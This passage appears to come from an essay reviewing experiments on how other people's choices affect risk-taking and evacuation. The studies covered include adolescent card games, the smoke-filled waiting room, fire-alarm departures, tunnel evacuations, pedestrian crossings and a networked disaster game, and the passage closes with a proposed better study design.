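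Slagter, da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers*, used a card game in which the chance of loss rises but its size doesn't. Players decide how many face-down cards to turn over. Each safe card earns 30 or 40 points, and a bomb loses the player 250 points and ends the round. Each safe card turned over makes the next one more likely to be a bomb. With one bomb among 32 cards and 30 points for each safe card, the best plan is to turn over 23.

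The 457 participants, aged 11 to 18, first played alone. Two or three weeks later they replayed the same rounds, this time seeing a choice by a friend or a popular classmate that differed from their own. They turned over 4.8 more cards on average after seeing a riskier choice, but only 0.9 fewer after seeing a more cautious one. In a third of the cases where the classmate was more cautious, they took more risk than they had alone.

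Riskier classmates appeared to influence participants more than cautious ones did, but the study had no comparison group that played the second session without seeing a classmate's choice. If participants would have turned over about two more cards in the second session anyway, both kinds of classmate had about the same effect, shifting participants' choices by just under three cards in opposite directions.

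People can follow others even when they already know the odds. *Information about others' choices selectively alters risk tolerance* (2021) reports that seeing a previous participant's choice changed how willing people aged 14 to 22 were to accept known risks, but not unknown ones. If they had been using the choice as evidence about the odds, we would expect it to affect their willingness to accept unknown risks instead.

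### Being watched and being urged on

People who see others' choices often know that others can see theirs. Tomova and Pessoa told students that their first choice on each balloon would appear on the others' screens, so a wish to look good could partly explain the results. To separate the effect of being seen from the effect of seeing others' choices, Slagter and colleagues told about half of their participants that classmates would see what they chose. This made no significant difference to how much participants followed their classmates.

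Lorenz and Kray found that 184 children and adolescents took less risk when they thought a peer was watching by webcam, but the evidence is weaker than that result suggests. The number of pumps did not change significantly, and the drop appeared only in a measure of risk-taking that Lorenz and Kray estimated by fitting a model to the choices. Participants who described themselves as easily influenced pumped more when they thought they were being watched. All participants were paid a flat 8 euros an hour, although they expected a small gift to depend on how well they did.

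Most other evidence suggests that adolescents take slightly more risks when others are watching. A meta-analysis quoted in *Meta-analysis*, an article on the method, found that being observed by peers increased risky decisions a little, and much more when the peers expressed a preference for risk. In a driving game described in *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, adolescents took more risks at traffic lights when peers were watching, but adults did not. In a later study, the effect disappeared when the peer group included a slightly older adult.

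Encouragement has a stronger effect than an audience. Lorenz and Kray describe an experiment from *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (Haddad and colleagues, 2014), in which being watched led only adolescents to take more risk, while a peer's encouragement led both adolescents and adults to do so. In *Peer-Influence on Risk-Taking in Male Adolescents with Mild to Borderline Intellectual Disabilities* (Bexkens, Huizenga and colleagues, 2018), some boys played the balloon task while recorded voices told them they were "chicken" if they stopped. Boys with no diagnosed disability or behaviour disorder averaged 29.6 pumps alone and 35.1 when urged on. Boys with an intellectual disability but no behaviour disorder averaged 29.0 alone and 42.6 when urged on.

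The taunts happened to be good advice, because a player who plans 35 pumps instead of 30 can expect to earn about 11 percent more. The boys also believed the voices belonged to others who had already played, so they had some reason to listen. A silent audience, by contrast, gives no information about when a balloon will burst, so any effect it has must come from something other than learning.

### Smoke in a waiting room

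Nobody in these games was in danger, but in 1968 Latané and Darley tested how people respond to an apparent emergency. Participants were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room through a wall vent. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the smoke thickened until it filled the room, while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror.

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) gives the rates of reporting the smoke: 75 percent for people who were alone, 38 percent when three participants were together, and 10 percent when a participant sat with two actors who ignored it. If three people had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, at least one would have reported it 98 percent of the time.

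Other people's inaction clearly discouraged a response, but it provided little information. The actors did nothing because they had been instructed to. Three real participants had all seen the same smoke, so each could learn from the others only how they interpreted it. If all three looked calm while waiting to see whether anyone else was worried, each would have seen two calm people and could have concluded that the smoke was harmless.

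The participants may also have thought that somebody else would report the smoke. One report is enough for everyone, so each person has less reason to report it when others could. Each person has to leave a room themselves, however, so the experiment is a poor guide to when people leave.

### When the alarm goes off

Kinateder and Warren avoided this problem by measuring whether people walked out. They told 150 participants that the study was about attention and head movements. A fire alarm sounded ten minutes into a picture-matching task. Some participants were alone, some had a companion who walked out, and some had a companion who glanced at the alarm and went on working. Half were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it. The table shows how many of the 25 people in each group left.

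| Companion | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 9 |
| Walked out | 23 | 15 |
| Stayed | 3 | 6 |

In the real room, a companion who stayed reduced the share of people who left from 68 to 12 percent, and one who walked out raised it to 92 percent. Imitation could therefore help or hinder an evacuation. The companion had no measurable effect on how soon those who left began to move.

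The companion in the real room was working for the experimenters, so her behaviour gave no information about whether there was a fire. Participants couldn't have known this, and could reasonably think she might have understood the alarm better than they did. Their ratings of the risk did not differ significantly between conditions. This hints that some followed her without changing their minds about the danger, although they gave the ratings afterwards.

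In the virtual room experiment, the experimenters told participants that their virtual companion was a recording of the previous participant. A recording can't respond to a fire that has just started, so its departure should have suggested, if anything, that the alarm was part of the experiment. More people still left when the companion did than when they were alone, but with groups of 25, that difference could easily be due to chance.

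In *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence*, Adetooto, Woo and colleagues tested whether fear or the behavior of others better explains people's decisions to leave when an alarm sounds. They had 22 participants write about a frightening memory, then set off an alarm during a grammar exercise. Participants' odds of leaving were an estimated 22 times higher if their companion left, but the plausible range runs from about 1.3 to more than 300 times. Skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature did not predict who would leave. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of fear or to measure the companion's effect precisely.

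An alarm sounds the same throughout, so these experiments don't show how people respond to growing danger. A test described in *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* (2018) comes closer. A bus stopped in a road tunnel and smoke began to surround it. The passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment but didn't expect smoke. They talked about it but stayed in their seats, even after a siren sounded at 13 seconds. At 27 seconds, after a recorded voice had told people to leave their vehicles, a group of four and a group of five got up. The next few passengers followed at 50 seconds.

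People may have delayed because the smoke and siren left them unsure what to do, rather than because they were waiting for somebody else to move. There was no comparison group of people sitting alone, who might also have waited for the announcement. The first nine departures also didn't set off an immediate rush.

Hesitating in a tunnel fire can be fatal. *Social Influence in Emergency Situations* (Kinateder, 2012) notes that 27 of the people who died in the Mont Blanc Tunnel in 1999 never left their vehicles. We can't tell how many stayed because others did. But Kinateder and Warren cite a later virtual tunnel fire in which participants took longer to decide to leave when virtual people were passive, so it is at least plausible that some stayed for that reason.

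People who know more may follow others less. The review *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites evidence that experts rely less than untrained people on what others seem to think about a risk. It also describes studies of cinema evacuations in which people who stayed in their seats could keep others from leaving. *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports that 162 people escaping a virtual library fire tended to take the route that most of the crowd took. This experiment shows that people follow others once they are moving, but it does not show what makes them start moving.

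### Crossing with a neighbour

Pedestrians at a red light decide when to enter danger rather than when to leave it, so imitating others leads them to take the risk sooner. Daneshi and Brass cite several studies in which people were more likely to cross against a red light when they were with others, particularly if the others started to cross. *Modeling Pedestrian's Conformity Violation Behavior* cites a questionnaire survey with a similar finding. Young people in Tehran interviewed for *How young pedestrians do explain their risky road crossing behaviors?* named following the crowd as one of their main reasons for crossing dangerously.

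Two pedestrians who step into the road together may not have influenced each other, since both may have seen the same gap in the traffic. Interviews and surveys have a different weakness, because people who broke the rules may blame the crowd to excuse themselves.

A pedestrian who starts to cross a road gives the people beside her some information, since she has probably looked at the traffic. But a gap that is safe for her may not be safe for someone who follows. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to cross and the next car is 6 seconds away. If she sets off at once, she has judged the gap correctly and has a second to spare, but someone who follows her 2 seconds later is still in the road when the car arrives.

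Crossing in a group can also reduce the danger. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, pedestrians said they felt safer in a large group because drivers could see it better. If they are right, each person who steps out gives the others a better reason to cross, even if that person hasn't looked at the traffic. This is a payoff externality that helps those who join in, the reverse of what happens in a bank run. Some pedestrians also said they would wait if their friends were waiting, because they would feel silly standing alone on the other side.

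### A disaster at an unknown time

*Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to a choice between staying and leaving under danger. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 at any time to leave. If a disaster struck, anyone who had not left lost everything. Players who avoided that loss also earned 10 cents for every other player who made the right choice. In the main tests, 2,480 people played in groups of 10 to 60, each connected to four others, and another 168 played alone.

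One player in each group knew whether a disaster was coming, but not when, and the rest knew only that one might be coming. Players who were still in the game could press a button to show "safe" or "danger" to the players they were connected to. Half of the games ended in a disaster after 75 seconds.

Of the 152 people who played alone without inside information, 65 (43 percent) left. People in groups were less likely to leave, which saved them money when no disaster was coming but hurt them when one was. In a disaster, no type of group did better than isolated players, and only groups of 10 or 20 in which people's contacts were also connected to one another did about as well.

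False reassurance seems to have been the main reason players didn't leave in time. Ten seconds into games with 20 players and a disaster on the way, about 40 percent of players were showing "safe," though nearly all of them had no information. Some later explained that they took the lack of news as a good sign. Each "safe" message made the people who saw it less likely to leave and more likely to send the same message. Participants in these games earned an average of $0.47, compared with the $2.90 each would have earned if everyone had left in time.

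Pressing "safe" was free, whereas leaving cost $1, so seeing someone leave should have been more convincing than receiving a message. In another experiment, Shirado and colleagues let players see when a contact had left. This helped more people escape in some groups, but people in groups were still less likely overall to leave than people on their own.

People who communicated in groups of 20 made the correct choice 55 to 63 percent of the time, depending on how they were connected, compared with 52 percent for people alone. The groups made far fewer needless exits, which cost $1 each, but missed more of the disasters, which cost far more.

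The people who stayed may also have been rational. Suppose a player expects eight others to leave if a disaster is coming. Leaving then makes her $1.80 better off if the disaster happens and $1 worse off if it doesn't, so she should leave if she thinks a disaster is more than 36 percent likely. The experimenters didn't tell players that the true chance was 50 percent, so someone who thought disasters were rare had good reason to stay.

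People may do better with practice. In a similar game described in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), groups improved over repeated rounds, and they improved most when players could change whom they were connected to. But few people experience real bank failures or tunnel fires often enough to learn this way.

### What a better test would need

Few studies combine private signals, visible exits and a growing hazard.

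| Study | Private signals | What people see others do | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomova and Pessoa | None | Choose a stopping point | Grows, but people choose in advance |
| Daneshi and Brass | None | Stop or carry on | Grows |
| Smoke-filled room | None | Ignore the smoke or react | Appears to grow |
| Kinateder and Warren | None | Leave or stay | Steady alarm |
| Shirado and colleagues | One informed player | Send messages and, in some groups, leave | Unknown to most players |

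The Berkeley clock game came close, but its traders were also racing for a limited number of places.

A better test would give each player in a group a new private signal every round about a hazard that might be rising. Players could leave whenever they liked, without affecting what the others earned. Some groups would see every exit, some would see none, and some would see exits that a computer displayed at random times, which the players would know meant nothing.

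People would be learning from others' exits if they responded to real ones but not to random ones, and just imitating if they responded equally to both. The experimenters could also use the private signals to work out whether each exit came too early or too late. The stakes would have to be high enough for mistakes to matter, unlike in Tomova and Pessoa's study, where following riskier peers cost students 9 cents.
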